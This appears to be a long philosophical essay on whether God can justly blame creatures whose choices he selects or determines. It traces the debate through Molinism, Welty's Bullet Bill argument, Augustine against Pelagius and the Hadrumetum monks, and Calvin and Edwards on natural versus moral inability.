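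Another problem with the theory is timing. Suppose God wonders whether there would be more good than evil if he created Adam and Eve. On this theory, the answer depends on which worlds are most like the actual one, and which world is actual depends partly on what God decides. Adams argues that if God had made no free creatures, the actual world would be no more like one where free people mostly choose well than one where they mostly choose badly. The answer therefore depends on God's having decided to make free creatures, so it cannot have guided that decision.

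Plantinga also appealed to our ordinary confidence about what people would have done. He imagined a mayor of Boston who takes a bribe of $35,000 to drop his opposition to a freeway, and thought the mayor would surely have taken $36,000 too. Adams agrees, but thinks this is true because the mayor actually took a bribe and an extra thousand dollars would not have put him off. Nobody at Keilah did anything comparable. Adams has more trouble with his own example of a butcher who, it seems, would certainly have sold him a pound of beef if he had asked. He suspects either that the butcher would only very probably have sold it or that the butcher's character would have determined the sale, but he is not altogether happy with either answer.

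According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plantinga responded in 1985 by asking what makes it true that he freely did something yesterday. Perhaps it is true only because he did it. A Molinist can then say that a counterfactual is true simply because the person is such that he would do the act. Flint similarly argues that a prediction can be true now because of what someone will do, so a counterfactual can be true because of what someone would do.

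The comparison works up to a point, since it shows that Adams cannot demand a cause for every truth about a free act. But Adams objected because Saul's siege never happens, whereas yesterday's act did happen and tomorrow's will. Some philosophers deny that truths need grounds at all. Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, instead supplies grounds by adopting David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as our own. Few people will want to accept that view in order to defend middle knowledge.

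The objection also bears on blame. Before God decided to make Anna, it was already true that she would steal if she were poor. God did not make it true, and Hasker argues that Molinists cannot consistently say that Anna did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a marriage proposal. If it is true that Stefana would accept John, it is true even if John never asks. In that case she never accepts him, so her acceptance cannot be what makes it true. If nobody is responsible for the truth about Anna, she might complain that she is stuck with it.

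A Molinist can answer that once Anna is actually poor, she makes the counterfactual true by stealing. Her theft would then explain why the counterfactual is true, much as Peter's denial explains God's belief about that denial. But God relied on that truth when he decided to create her, so her theft would have to explain something that partly explains why she exists. This looks like the kind of circular explanation that middle knowledge was meant to avoid.

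If Adams is right, nobody can blame God for failing to pick creatures who would never sin, because there was no truth about which creatures those were, and God could only take risks. Adams does not think this clears God entirely, since God could very plausibly have acted in ways that would *probably* have produced better-behaved creatures.

### Is selecting as bad as determining?

Suppose, though, that middle knowledge is possible. In *Concordia del libre arbitrio*, Molina sets out to show that we, not God, cause our sins through our free choice. Molinists have often added that Calvinists cannot say the same, because a God who determines sins is the author of those sins. In 2016 the philosopher Greg Welty replied that if determining sins would make God guilty, so would choosing to create people he knows will sin.

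Welty compares two murders, which McNabb (2018) retells in *Super Mario Strikes Back*. In the first, someone shoots a victim with an ordinary gun. In the second, the gun fires Bullet Bills, living bullets from the Super Mario video games, which Welty supposes have libertarian freedom. The shooter knows that the next pull of the trigger would create a Bullet Bill who would freely kill Angie, that the one after would create another who would freely kill Beth, and so on. He pulls the trigger. Each Bullet Bill is responsible for a killing, but Welty does not see how that makes the shooter any less responsible.

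A Molinist might object that the shooter relies on truths about Bullet Bill that he did not make and cannot change. But as Welty points out, anyone who fires an ordinary gun relies on laws of nature that he did not make either.

Welty's argument concerns only the maker, and nothing in the story excuses Bullet Bill. A libertarian, then, will excuse a creature whose act God determined but can still blame one whom God selected.

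Keathley (2018), in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, replies that Welty leaves out intentions. On Molina's view, the evil intention begins in the person who does the evil, whereas a God who determines everything ultimately puts it there. The difference is real, but it mainly explains why Bullet Bill is guilty. The shooter has a murderous intention of his own, and it does not matter to Angie's family where Bullet Bill got his. Keathley adds that Welty's argument, if it worked, would count against everyone who believes that God knows the future. That seems too broad, because if Hasker is right, a God with simple foreknowledge is like a shooter who learns what Bullet Bill will do only after he has decided to fire.

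*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* describes a case that can help test whether selection itself is the problem, because the person in the maker's role has no murderous aim. A mob has kidnapped the children of Jen, a psychologist, and will harm them unless she gets somebody to hit her in anger. She knows that her patient George is sensitive about his looks, so she insults them until he slaps her. Nothing determined George to do it, and he deserves at least some blame. Jen may well have been justified, but she is in no position to condemn him, because she wanted him to hit her and did everything she could to bring it about.

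The article contrasts Jen with a parent who makes the children attend a family function, knowing that they will probably be rude. The parent can still scold them, because their rudeness was not part of the plan. A God who selects is like Jen if he puts people in a situation so that they will sin, but more like the parent if he puts them there for another reason and their sin is only a side effect.

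A theological determinist may likewise want to say that God determines sins only as side effects of something good. The article argues that this is much harder to believe of a God who determines everything. If freedom is compatible with being determined, such a God could have made everyone freely do right. So if people sin anyway, he presumably needed their sins for some purpose.

A God who determines what Anna and Ben do can have any of the 16 histories, including the four with no theft, so if Anna steals, he must have preferred a history in which she does. A God who only selects can choose from just four histories if he wants both of them to exist. Anna steals in all four, so he can want her to exist and still regret the theft. This difference in what God could have had instead, rather than in how directly he causes the act, is the best reason to think selecting is less bad than determining.

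But this excuse works only to the extent that God had no better alternative. God could have made only Ben and kept him poor, and nobody would have stolen, so God still needs a reason for making Anna. Muslim theologians told a story about three brothers in which the one in hell asks why God, knowing how he would turn out, did not let him die as a child. A developer who tests several trained models and releases one that misbehaved also needs a reason if a better one was available.

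Molinists prefer their God to the open theists' God because he can achieve more through creatures' free choices. But the more he can achieve this way, the harder it is to say that he could not have prevented a creature's sin. If God could find help that kept Mary sinless without taking away her freedom, he needs a reason for not doing the same for Pharaoh.

McNabb offers a reason of this kind. He concedes Welty's argument and even accepts that God must in some sense be the author of sin. But he thinks the best worlds are those in which God becomes man to redeem people who have gone astray, and that these worlds are better still if people leave and return freely. This may justify God in making sinners, but since redemption requires sin, his plan requires them to sin, which makes him more like Jen than like the parent.

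Exodus raises the same difficulty for a Molinist reading of Pharaoh. If God hardened Pharaoh without acting on his will, only by putting him in circumstances where he would freely refuse, then Pharaoh deserves blame. But God says he let Pharaoh live to show his power, and the plagues that showed it came because Pharaoh refused. If God made this man king because he would refuse, then God wanted the refusal, and it is not clear that God can ask Pharaoh in good faith how long he will keep refusing.

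## When even the good will is a gift: Augustine against the Pelagians

Molina and Báñez disagreed about how God's help works on the will, but both thought nobody could do good without it. Augustine had won that argument for their church more than a thousand years earlier, against Pelagius and his followers. He used the word grace for the help God gives people, without their earning it, to will and do good. If nobody can even want the good without grace, a person who does wrong lacks something only God could have supplied, and may reasonably ask why anyone blames him.

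### The evil will has no cause behind it

Augustine started much closer to Pelagius. In *On Free Choice of the Will*, which he finished by 395, Evodius asks why some rational creatures never sin, some always do, and others go back and forth. Since they are all the same kind of being, he thinks something must make their wills differ. In Peter King's translation, *On the Free Choice of the Will, On Grace and Free Choice* (2010), Augustine replies that if he named a cause of the will, Evodius would only ask what caused that. He adds that no such cause could explain guilt. If nobody could resist it, yielding to it is not a sin, and if people could resist it, they can avoid sin by doing so.

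Augustine also compares duty to a debt. People owe only what they have received, so nobody is at fault for lacking what he did not receive. Someone who has received free will and more than enough ability is at fault if he does not do what he ought. By this rule, a maker can blame only creatures it has equipped to do what they ought.

At the time, Augustine thought that people supplied their own faith. In *On the Predestination of the Saints*, written near the end of his life, he recalls thinking that God foresaw who would believe, chose them, and then gave them the power to do good. Augustine gave up this view around 396, when Simplician of Milan asked him about Jacob and Esau. Paul writes that God preferred Jacob to his twin before either had been born or had done anything good or bad, so that the choice would not depend on works. In *Two Questions About the Epistle to the Romans*, Augustine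 tells Simplician that he was not satisfied with his own earlier explanations of Paul.

But if God could choose Jacob for faith he did not yet have, God could also have chosen him for works he had not yet done, and Paul had ruled that out. Augustine concluded that faith must be a gift too. Paul's question to the Corinthians, "What do you have that you did not receive?", convinced him. He later wrote that in answering Simplician he had tried hard to defend free choice, but that God's grace had won.

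In the same work Augustine explained that God hardens people by withholding mercy, not by making them worse. On this account God left Pharaoh as he was, which sounds milder than Exodus. But if Pharaoh could not want to obey without God's mercy, God settled the outcome by withholding it. And by Augustine's earlier rule, Pharaoh should not be at fault for lacking what he never received.

### What Pelagius was defending

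Pelagius, who came from Britain and taught in Rome, wanted Christians to live better lives. Augustine reports that Pelagius lost his temper when a bishop quoted a prayer from Augustine's *Confessions*, which asks God to give what he commands and then to command what he likes. His anger is understandable, because a person who takes the prayer seriously can always excuse his disobedience by saying that God has not yet given him the ability to obey.

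Pelagius separated three things in every good act: being able to do it, willing it, and doing it. He held that God gives the ability, while the willing and the doing are ours. In his example, God gives us the power to see, but we decide whether to use it well or badly. Pelagius could therefore thank God for every good act and still give the person credit. He also counted God's law, Christ's example and the forgiveness of past sins as grace, and denied only that God has to work on the will itself.

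Baker (2003), in *Why Christians Should Not Be Libertarians*, quotes Pelagius asking how anyone can answer to God for a sin that is not his own. Pelagius reasoned that a necessary sin is not the sinner's own, and that any sin that is his own is voluntary and avoidable. He applied the same thought to commands. In a letter to a young noblewoman named Demetrias, he wrote that people who plead human weakness accuse God of not knowing what he made or what he ordered. In Pelagius's view, a just God would not command the impossible and then punish people for failing. He even quoted Augustine's lines about causes that nobody can resist.

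Augustine had a partial answer to the quotation. King points out that the same book already treats ignorance and unruly desires as penalties that Adam's sin brought on everyone, so it never described present-day people as having all of Adam's original freedom. On commands, Baker borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Matthews. "If you ought to do it, you can" may mean that you can do it without grace, as Pelagius thought, or that you can, though perhaps only with grace. Augustine could accept the second reading, but it does little to help a person to whom God does not give the grace, which is the case in dispute.

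In May 418 a council of African bishops at Carthage condemned the view that grace only makes it easier to do what free will could do without it. It also condemned anyone who denied that newborn children inherit sin from Adam that baptism must remove. Pope Zosimus excommunicated Pelagius the same year. King calls the political manoeuvres Augustine used to secure papal and imperial decrees "rather shabby". These manoeuvres did not answer Pelagius's argument about impossible commands.

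### The monks who wanted prayer instead of rebuke

The sharpest version of the objection came from people who agreed with Augustine. Around 426, monks at Hadrumetum, now Sousse in Tunisia, were reading one of his letters against the Pelagians. According to King, some of them decided that they should not reprimand a brother who misbehaved, but should pray that God would set him straight. Two young monks, Cresconius and Felix, travelled to Augustine to tell him that the monastery was in an uproar. In his reply to the monks, which editors print with *On Grace and Free Will*, Augustine asked how God could save the world without grace, and how he could judge it without free will. These questions explain why Augustine wanted to keep both grace and free will, but not how the two are compatible.

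Augustine tried to do that in *A Treatise on Rebuke and Grace*, where he lets an objector make the case at length. In the chapter that CCEL titles *Objections to the Use of Rebuke*, the man says that his superiors may tell him what to do and thank God if he does it. If he doesn't, they should ask God to give him the love he lacks. He admits that he would deserve rebuke if he could give himself this love, if he could receive it and did not, or if God offered it and he refused. But according to Scripture, God prepares even the will, so he thinks none of these applies to him. An editor's note calls the speaker a Pelagian, which is a little misleading. A Pelagian would use the speech to show that Augustine's doctrine must be false, whereas the monks believed the doctrine and thought the excuse followed from it.

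Augustine first answers that the man is at fault because his own will is bad, and that refusing to hear about it is a further fault. The objector can grant that his will is bad and still maintain that he could not get a better one.

So Augustine goes back to Adam, whom God made upright and who fell by his own evil will. Everyone since has inherited the damage, and Augustine sees no reason why a fault should belong less to each person because everybody has it. He allows that people call inherited sins the sins of others, since they come from our parents, but he says they are also ours because all of us sinned in Adam. A baptised monk who sins has even less excuse, because he received grace and then lost it by his own choice.

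The monk replies that he received faith but not perseverance, the gift of remaining good until death. Augustine concedes that perseverance is a gift, since Jesus prayed that Peter's faith would not fail, and nobody prays to God for something people can supply themselves. But he insists that the monk could have persevered in what he had heard and kept, if he had wanted to. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the monk's complaint that God did not make him want to.

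Augustine imagines someone asking why God gives perseverance to one of his children and not to another, and answers that he does not know. He makes the question harder by adding that God could have let those who later fell away die while they were still good. He thinks it would be madness to say that God lacked the power to do this or did not foresee their fall. The brother in hell in the Muslim story makes the same complaint, and Augustine's only reply to it is that God's judgments are just and beyond our understanding.

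### Rebuke as medicine

Augustine is much more convincing when he explains what rebuke is for. Rebuke hurts, and a person who feels ashamed of himself is more likely to pray for help. The objector wants other people to pray for him, but rebuke might get him to pray for himself.

God can correct someone without rebuke. After Peter's denial, Jesus only looked at him, and Peter wept. But God can also teach people without preachers, as Paul said had happened to him, and nobody at Hadrumetum concluded that preachers should keep quiet. If the monks accept commands and prayers as ways God changes people, they have no good reason to leave out rebuke. Since no superior knows whom God has predestined to be saved, superiors should rebuke everyone who sins.

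This is a good reply to fatalism. If God has decided to reform a monk through a rebuke, the rebuke is part of how the monk reforms, so it would be foolish to withhold it just because the result depends on God.

This does not show that the monk deserves the rebuke, though. Doctors give bitter medicine to people who fell ill through no fault of their own, so the objector could accept the treatment and still deny that he is to blame. Augustine also cannot defend rebuke only as treatment, because he says it is a punishment for a sinner who turns out not to be among the predestined. It won't cure such a man, so if it is just, he must deserve it.

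### Two kinds of help

Augustine's case for desert therefore depends on Adam, and Adam seems to have the same excuse as the monk. Adam did not persevere, so apparently God had not given him perseverance. Augustine also could not say that God withheld it as a punishment, because Adam had not yet done anything wrong.

Augustine solved this problem by distinguishing two kinds of help. Food is an example of the first. Nobody can live without it, but it will not keep alive a man determined to die. Happiness is an example of the second, because anyone who receives it is happy at once. God gave Adam help of the first kind, and he gives the saints, meaning those he has predestined, help of the second.

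| | Adam's help | The saints' help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without it | He cannot persevere | They cannot persevere |
| With it | He can persevere if he wills to | They do persevere |
| What decides whether he or they will to | His own free choice | God, who works the willing in them |

Augustine thought the saints needed the stronger help because they are weaker than Adam. Adam had no bad desires to fight and nobody to frighten him, so God could leave the choice to him. If people in their present state had only Adam's kind of help, Augustine says, their wills would give way under temptation. He did not think the stronger help made the saints less free, and he considered their final inability to sin a greater freedom than Adam's ability not to sin.

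He then makes an important concession. If God had not given Adam and the angels the help without which they could not stay good, their fall would not have been their own fault. The old rule about debts is still there, with an exception for those who lack the help because they have already sinned. Put together, his argument runs like this:

1. A creature without the help it needs to do right is not at fault, unless it has lost the help through its own sin.
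2. Adam had the help he needed and fell by his own free choice, so he was at fault.
3. Adam's descendants lack this help as a penalty for his sin.
4. Adam's sin is also theirs.
5. So they have lost the help through their own sin, and they are at fault.

Critics have questioned the second step because it is hard to see how a creature that God made entirely good could want anything bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) notes that free will may explain how the first sin was possible without explaining why anyone committed it. Augustine thought that some angels fell and others stood firm by the same free will, and he gave no further cause, just as he had given Evodius none. The lack of a further cause will not trouble a libertarian about free will, but the fourth step is much harder to defend.

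### Guilty of what Adam did

Julian, bishop of Eclanum in southern Italy, lost his post because he would not join in condemning Pelagius, and he spent much of the 420s arguing with Augustine. He held that sin is an act of will, so a newborn, who cannot yet choose to sin, cannot be a sinner. He called the God Augustine described a persecutor of newborns, and it made no sense to him that God would forgive adults their own sins but hold babies responsible for someone else's.

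Augustine accepted that consequence. In another letter to the monks, he wrote that infants who die unbaptised, before doing anything good or bad, will be condemned for original sin alone, the sin they inherit from Adam. His main answer to Julian was that babies plainly suffer, and that a just God would not let them suffer if they were innocent. Julian does have to explain that suffering, but he can do so without inherited guilt, because suffering need not be a punishment. It would also be odd to defend God's justice in letting a baby fall ill by saying that God condemns the baby too.

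Augustine also never settled how guilt could pass from Adam to anyone else. As King says, people normally become guilty by doing something wrong, and infants have done nothing. In *On Free Choice* Augustine considered four accounts of where souls come from, but he never chose between them. If all souls descend from Adam's, then everyone was, at least in some sense, present when he sinned. If God creates a new soul for each child, then God himself joins an innocent soul to a damaged nature. Augustine also relied on a Latin translation in which Paul seems to say that all sinned *in* Adam. Most scholars now take the Greek to mean that death spread to everyone *because* everyone sinned, as Julian already did.

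King illustrates Augustine's position with an employer who has dismissed two embezzlers and later finds them begging in the street. The employer owes them nothing. If he gives money to one, that is a kindness, and the other has no right to complain. This works well as a defence of giving grace to some people and not others. But the objector at Hadrumetum was asking about blame, and Adam's descendants are more like the embezzlers' children. The employer need not give them money either, but he would be wrong to blame them for the theft.

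The church eventually kept most of what Augustine said about grace. In 529 a small council of bishops at Orange, in southern Gaul, ruled that even the first wish to believe comes from God. It also ruled that those who think Adam passed on bodily death but not sin make God unjust, because God would then be punishing people who have no guilt. Julian had started from the same principle, that punishment requires guilt, but concluded that infants are not being punished.

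The bishops were more cautious about people who fall away. They condemned the idea that God predestines anyone to evil, and said all the baptised can, with Christ's help, do what their salvation requires if they are willing to work at it. A monk in that position has something like the help Adam had, and is easier to blame than the monk Augustine described.

### Was the late Augustine a compatibilist?

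Baker thinks Augustine was a compatibilist and that other Christians should be too. She argues that people will what is good only if God causes them to, and that some people do will what is good. God therefore causes their good will, so it cannot have libertarian freedom. Augustine still called it free. He told the monks at Hadrumetum that the men who made David king did so willingly, without being forced, and that God had worked this willingness in them.

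Baker extends the argument to bad acts, because it would be strange for freedom to mean one thing when we do right and another when we do wrong. In her view people are responsible when, roughly, they have the will they want to have, and Augustine blamed sinners because they sin willingly. Calvin later found much the same idea in Augustine. Baker allows that Adam may have had libertarian freedom before his fall.

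The philosopher Thomas Talbott replied in *Why Christians Should Not Be Determinists* (2008) that the exception for Adam is crucial. Augustine said outright that nothing causes an evil will, and he treated God's hardening of a heart as a response to corruption that God had not caused. Augustine's whole case that the damned deserve their punishment therefore depends on a choice that nothing determined. Eleonore Stump, whom Baker quotes, likewise thinks Augustine never abandoned the basic view of the will in *On Free Choice*.

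Talbott also asks about credit. Augustine held that the saints cannot take credit for their good wills, because God produced them. But if people deserve no credit for a good will that God causes, they should deserve no blame for a bad will that he causes. Theologians who believe that God determines both must explain the difference. Augustine's explanation is that God causes only the good will, though for everyone born after Adam this explanation again depends on inherited guilt.

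Katherin Rogers thinks Augustine was more consistent than this. In *Augustine's compatibilism* (2004), she argues that he was a compatibilist from his first work on freedom to his last, even about Adam, and that this exposes him to the charge of making God the ultimate cause of sin. In *Augustine's rejection of the free-will defence* (2007), Couenhoven holds that the late Augustine stopped defending God by appeal to free will but still denied that God was responsible for the origin of evil. Couenhoven later defended much of Augustine's doctrine of original sin on compatibilist grounds in *Stricken by Sin, Cured by Christ*, which Drever reviews.

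The passages about the two kinds of help fit Talbott's reading best. Augustine says that God works the willing in the saints but left Adam's willing to Adam, a contrast that would have little point if God had determined both. But neither theory of freedom gives much support to inherited guilt. A libertarian has no reason to blame a child for Adam's choice. A compatibilist can blame an adult for his own bad will wherever it came from, but doesn't need Adam's guilt to explain that blame, and a baby who has not yet willed anything is still innocent.

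The stronger help also makes it harder to defend God. If it leaves the saints freer than Adam was, God could have given it to Adam without reducing his freedom, and Adam would not have fallen. Augustine says that God wanted to show first what free will could do and then what grace and justice could do, and that God thought it better to bring good out of evil than to allow no evil. Even if that justifies leaving the choice to Adam, the monk at Hadrumetum never had that choice.

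## Which kind of inability excuses: Calvin and Edwards

The monk at Hadrumetum said he could not do better because God had not given him a better will. John Calvin, who relied heavily on Augustine, thought this excuse confuses necessity with compulsion. In Book 2 of the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he explains that a person acts under compulsion when an outside force moves him against his will. A person acts from necessity when he cannot act otherwise, though he may still act gladly.

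Calvin uses God and the devil to show that a being can act both necessarily and willingly. God cannot do evil because his goodness has no limit, but nobody forces him to be good. The devil can do nothing but evil and still does it willingly. Calvin concludes that fallen people also sin both necessarily and willingly, since their own corrupt desires move them.

The Catholic theologian Albert Pighius objected that nobody punishes the sword after a murder, and that people who sin by necessity seem to be swords in God's hand. Calvin replied that this necessity does not remove the sinner's deliberate will (quoted in Scriptural Mormonism, *John Calvin Responding to Albert Pighius*, 2026). This distinguishes people from swords, which have no will. But small children often do harm willingly and are not to blame for it, so Calvin still has to explain why willingness is enough for blame.

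Sometimes Calvin argues instead that the wicked cannot plead their inability because it began when Adam voluntarily submitted to the devil. He also quotes Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot, who thought the will has no excuse because it enslaved itself while it was free. The devil, too, became wicked by falling. But if blame depends on an earlier free choice, Calvin has the same trouble as Augustine in explaining how Adam's choice could be anyone else's. Among these examples, only God has no such choice in his past, and his case concerns praise rather than blame.

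### Natural and moral inability

Jonathan Edwards tried to show that a bad will deserves blame wherever it came from. In *Freedom of the Will* (1754), he argued against the people he called Arminians, who held that people deserve praise or blame only if nothing makes their choices necessary. The name comes from Jacobus Arminius, a Dutch theologian who had tried to moderate Calvin's doctrines. According to Thomason (2012), in *Jonathan Edwards on the Freedom and the Will*, it also covered later critics who went further than Arminius had.

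Edwards begins with definitions in a chapter that CCEL prints as *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability*. Natural necessity comes from natural causes, whatever a person wants. People feel pain when something wounds them, they agree that two and two make four once they understand the words, and they fall when nothing holds them up. Moral necessity comes from habits, dispositions and motives. The matching kinds of inability are:

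- **Natural inability.** A person cannot do something even if he wants to, because of a defect in his understanding or his body, or because of an obstacle outside him.
- **Moral inability.** A person cannot do something only because he lacks the inclination, or because a contrary inclination is stronger.

Moral inability can keep people from doing wrong as well as from doing right. A loving child may be morally unable to kill his father. A drunkard may be unable to refuse a drink in some circumstances, and a very malicious man may be unable to wish his enemy well.

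Edwards insists that moral necessity can be just as strict as natural necessity. Someone with twenty degrees of strength can overcome ten degrees of difficulty but not thirty, whether they are resisting a temptation or lifting a weight. The two kinds differ in what causes the act, not in how firmly the cause and the act are connected.

Edwards also thinks moral inability is universal. In his view, the will always follows the strongest motive, so nobody can choose differently than he does, given his motives at the time. The size of the shortfall makes no difference, since a man who can lift at most a hundred pounds is as unable to lift a hundred and one as to lift ten thousand. So if moral inability excused people, it would excuse everyone for everything.

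Edwards would prefer not to call moral inability an inability at all. A malicious man can keep his hand from striking if he wants to. He has the physical ability, the understanding and the opportunity, and "nothing is wanting but a will".

### Changing one fact

An example from CCEL's *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey* shows how the test works. Suppose someone generously pays off a man's debts, and the man, who has an ungrateful temper, feels no gratitude. A judge using Edwards's test would reason like this:

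1. The man ought to feel grateful.
2. He knows who paid and understands what it cost.
3. He would feel grateful if he had a better temper, so only his own disposition prevents it.
4. His inability is therefore moral, and he is to blame.

If the benefactor had instead paid secretly, and the man had no way of finding out, his inability to feel thankful would be natural, because even the most grateful person could not feel thankful to a benefactor he had never heard of. Edwards says that this kind of inability excuses him entirely. Edwards could still condemn the man's temper, which is as ungrateful as before, because he thinks bad dispositions deserve blame in themselves, but he could not blame the man for failing to thank this benefactor.

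Edwards's best-known example, as told in the modernised version of his book, Edwards (2006), *Freedom of the Will*, involves two prisoners who have offended their king. The king offers each of them freedom and honours if he will come out and beg for pardon. The first is truly sorry and wants to come, but the gates are still locked. The second has no chains and an open door, but he is so proud and spiteful that he cannot be willing to come. Edwards doubts that anyone would call the two equally blameless merely because neither was able to come out.

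Pharaoh is like the second prisoner. He was unwilling to let the Israelites go, so by Edwards's test he is to blame. But the king in the story did not make his prisoner proud, whereas God says he hardened Pharaoh's heart.

### Why Edwards thinks a bad will is no excuse

Daniel Whitby, an English clergyman and one of Edwards's main opponents, wrote that nobody deserves praise for what he could not avoid, and also accepted that God cannot help being good. In *God's moral Excellency necessary, yet virtuous and praiseworthy* (CCEL), Edwards replies that if both claims were true, we would owe God no more thanks for his goodness than we owe a jewel for being hard and beautiful.

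A critic could say that God is a special case because nobody made him good. Edwards responds with the example of Jesus's human soul, which he argues necessarily willed what was holy and still deserved praise and reward. Christians believe that God created that soul. The example will persuade only people who share this belief, and like the first one, it concerns praise rather than blame. Augustine denied that the saints can take credit for good wills that God gave them, so even some of Edwards's allies might not accept the principle behind the example.

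Edwards's argument about degrees of wickedness does not depend on theology. In CCEL's *The case of such as are given up of God to sin*, he considers Whitby's suggestion that people whom God abandons to their sins find it extremely hard, but not impossible, to do good. Edwards says that if ten degrees of difficulty would make a good act impossible and excuse a man completely, nine degrees should remove nine tenths of the blame. A man with an almost overwhelming tendency to evil would then be much less to blame than a man with only a slight one, and the worst people would be innocent.

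But people ordinarily think worse of someone who hurts others out of deep and settled hatred, and they mean it as further criticism when they say that cruelty is in his nature. They treat natural difficulty as Edwards expects, blaming a man less for failing to help if helping would have been very hard for him however much he wanted to.

Edwards seems right about malice, but addiction is a harder case for his view. Many people partly excuse a drunkard who hates his drinking and has tried to stop. A libertarian can also avoid concluding that the worst people are innocent by blaming them for the earlier choices that made them so bad. This is Bernard's answer again, and it works only if they made such choices. If a maker had given a creature its malice from the beginning, the libertarian would have to excuse the creature, and would probably accept that result.

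Edwards also argues that if being unwilling excused people from obeying, a command could bind only those who were already willing, and nobody could be guilty of disobedience. This is a good answer to someone who offers unwillingness itself as an excuse. But a libertarian excuses only people who *could not* have been willing, and denies that this includes everyone who disobeys. The argument works against the libertarian only if Edwards is also right that an unwilling person is never able, at that moment, to will otherwise.

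### The choice before the first choice

Edwards thought his opponents were asking for a kind of freedom that could not exist. In CCEL's *Showing the manifest inconsistence of the Arminian notion of Liberty of Will*, he takes them to mean that a choice is free only if the will itself determines it. The will determines things by choosing, so the argument runs:

1. Every free choice results from an earlier choice.
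2. If the earlier choice is free, it results from a still earlier one.
3. The series must begin somewhere, with a choice that has none before it.
4. The will did not determine that first choice, so the first choice is not free.
5. Every later choice follows from the first, so none of them is free either.

Adding more choices doesn't help. If something outside a chain moves its first link, the chain does not move itself, even if it has ten thousand links and each pulls the next. Edwards's opponents could say that the first choice has no cause. He answers that it would then be an accident, and that nobody gains dignity from being able to act at random.

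Albert Taylor Bledsoe, an American critic, thought this argument succeeded but proved much less than people supposed. In *An Examination of President Edwards' Inquiry into the Freedom of the Will* (1845), he grants that Edwards refuted the idea that the will determines itself, but says it does not follow that motives determine the will. Earlier critics had conceded that something must determine the will, and then had trouble saying what. Bledsoe thinks a motive may be only a condition of choosing. For example, nobody can choose tea unless tea is available, but the tea does not produce the choice.

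Bledsoe also examines how Edwards uses the word "cause". Edwards says he sometimes means anything earlier that is part of the reason an event happens, whether or not it has any positive influence. A libertarian could agree that every choice has causes in this weak sense, but Edwards needs the stronger claim that motives guarantee the choice.

Edwards's claim that the strongest motive always determines the choice has a similar weakness. He says that what appears most agreeable to the mind is hardly distinct from what the mind prefers. If so, the claim that people always choose what appears most agreeable comes close to saying that they choose what they choose. He avoids this when he defines a motive's strength as its tendency, before the choice, to move the will. But then he needs evidence, beyond the choice itself, that the motive with the greatest tendency always determines it.

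Edwards has further trouble explaining how a man chooses a square on a chessboard when no square attracts the man more than another. He answers that the man can decide to leave it to accident and touch whichever square his eye happens to be on. Thomason points out that the man might then have to choose which accident to follow, so Edwards would face a regress of his own. Thomason thinks Edwards can escape it if people have some automatic mechanism for picking one item out of several. But a libertarian may also want to end a series of choices with something that was not itself chosen.

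Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would show that nobody has libertarian freedom, not that people can be blamed despite moral inability. Someone who still thought that blame requires that freedom could conclude that nobody is blameworthy in the basic sense, as Pereboom does about a world that God determines.

### Where the inclination came from

The obvious objection to blaming the proud prisoner is that he did not choose to be proud. In a later book, excerpted in SermonIndex's *The attempt of Edwards to reconcile the scheme of necessity*, Bledsoe calls it unquestionable that what we cannot possibly avoid is neither our virtue nor our fault. Daniel Whedon, an American Methodist, made a similar case at length in 1864. He held that people are responsible for a choice only if they had the power to choose otherwise, and that the power to do whatever they choose is not enough. On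 this view, a drunkard who cannot want to stop drinking is not responsible merely because he could stop if he wanted to.

Edwards replies that a will is bad because of its nature, not its cause. Ingratitude, for example, is ugly in itself. If a bad will were bad only because it had a bad cause, that cause would need a bad cause of its own, and so on without end, so there would be no wickedness anywhere. Someone who produces wickedness in another person may well be wicked for doing so, but then both have wicked wills and each deserves blame for their own, as with the hired killer and the person who hired him.

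The reply works against anyone who thinks that every bad will must get its badness from an earlier one. But Bledsoe and Whedon need only say that a person is not to blame if someone or something else determined what he would will. They can trace blame back to a free choice and stop there.

Edwards thinks the complaint also depends on confusing two meanings of "author". A man is the author of a blow if he chose to strike it. He cannot be the author of his first choice in that way, because he made no earlier one, but he is still the one who makes it. In Edwards's view, that is enough for blame by the standard of common sense. Ordinary people, he says, blame those who do wrong from the heart without first investigating what determined the heart.

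Edwards adds that the word "cannot" misleads us. Children learn it when something stops them from doing what they want, so they connect it with being innocent. Philosophers then use it for any choice that is certain to happen, and people still associate it with innocence.

This may explain why the complaint is appealing, but it does not show that the complaint is mistaken. The evidence from common sense is also weaker than Edwards suggests. People rarely ask where a man's cruelty came from because they usually have no way of knowing. When they learn that he had a brutal childhood, many blame him less, even though his cruelty is unchanged.

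Edwards has a separate answer for the sinner who says he wishes he could love God. He thinks such a man doesn't really want to love God, only to avoid the unpleasant results of not loving him, and that there is no virtue in that. This must often be true, but it seems too strong as a general rule, because a person can be ashamed of his own cruelty even when it has no bad consequences for him. On Baker's version of compatibilism, that person might be excused because he does not have the will he wants to have, but Edwards would still blame him.

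Edwards uses the same reasoning against John Taylor, an English critic of the doctrine of original sin, who had argued that God could not have created Adam righteous because Adam first had to choose to be righteous. Edwards answers that this first choice would then not have been a righteous one, since no righteousness came before it. He thinks God can create someone who is good from the start and deserves praise for it. By the same argument, a maker could create someone who is malicious from the start and deserves blame for it.

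Modern philosophers have tested this strong claim with stories about people whose desires someone else installed. Edwards did not think God had made Adam wicked, and he treated the first sin, and whether God is its author, as separate questions. He does establish that unwillingness alone is a poor excuse. A judge who wants to excuse the proud prisoner has to point to something in how the prisoner became proud.

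### Whether earlier Calvinists agreed

Charles Finney, an American revivalist who rejected Edwards's account of ability, treated Edwards in *Lecture 31 Natural Ability* as the representative of the common Calvinist view, because nobody Finney knew had stated it more clearly. But Edwards himself says in his preface, digitised by the National Library of Scotland, that he does not mind being called a Calvinist but does not depend on Calvin.

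The historian Richard Muller thinks Edwards gave up a power of choice that older theologians in Calvin's Reformed tradition had defended. He argued this in *Jonathan Edwards and the Absence of Free Choice* (2011) and at greater length in *Divine Will and Human Choice* (2017). On his reading, most of these theologians believed that God decrees what people will choose and that people still have a real power to choose the opposite, much as Báñez's sitting man keeps the ability to stand. Muller thinks they were neither libertarians nor compatibilists in the modern sense.

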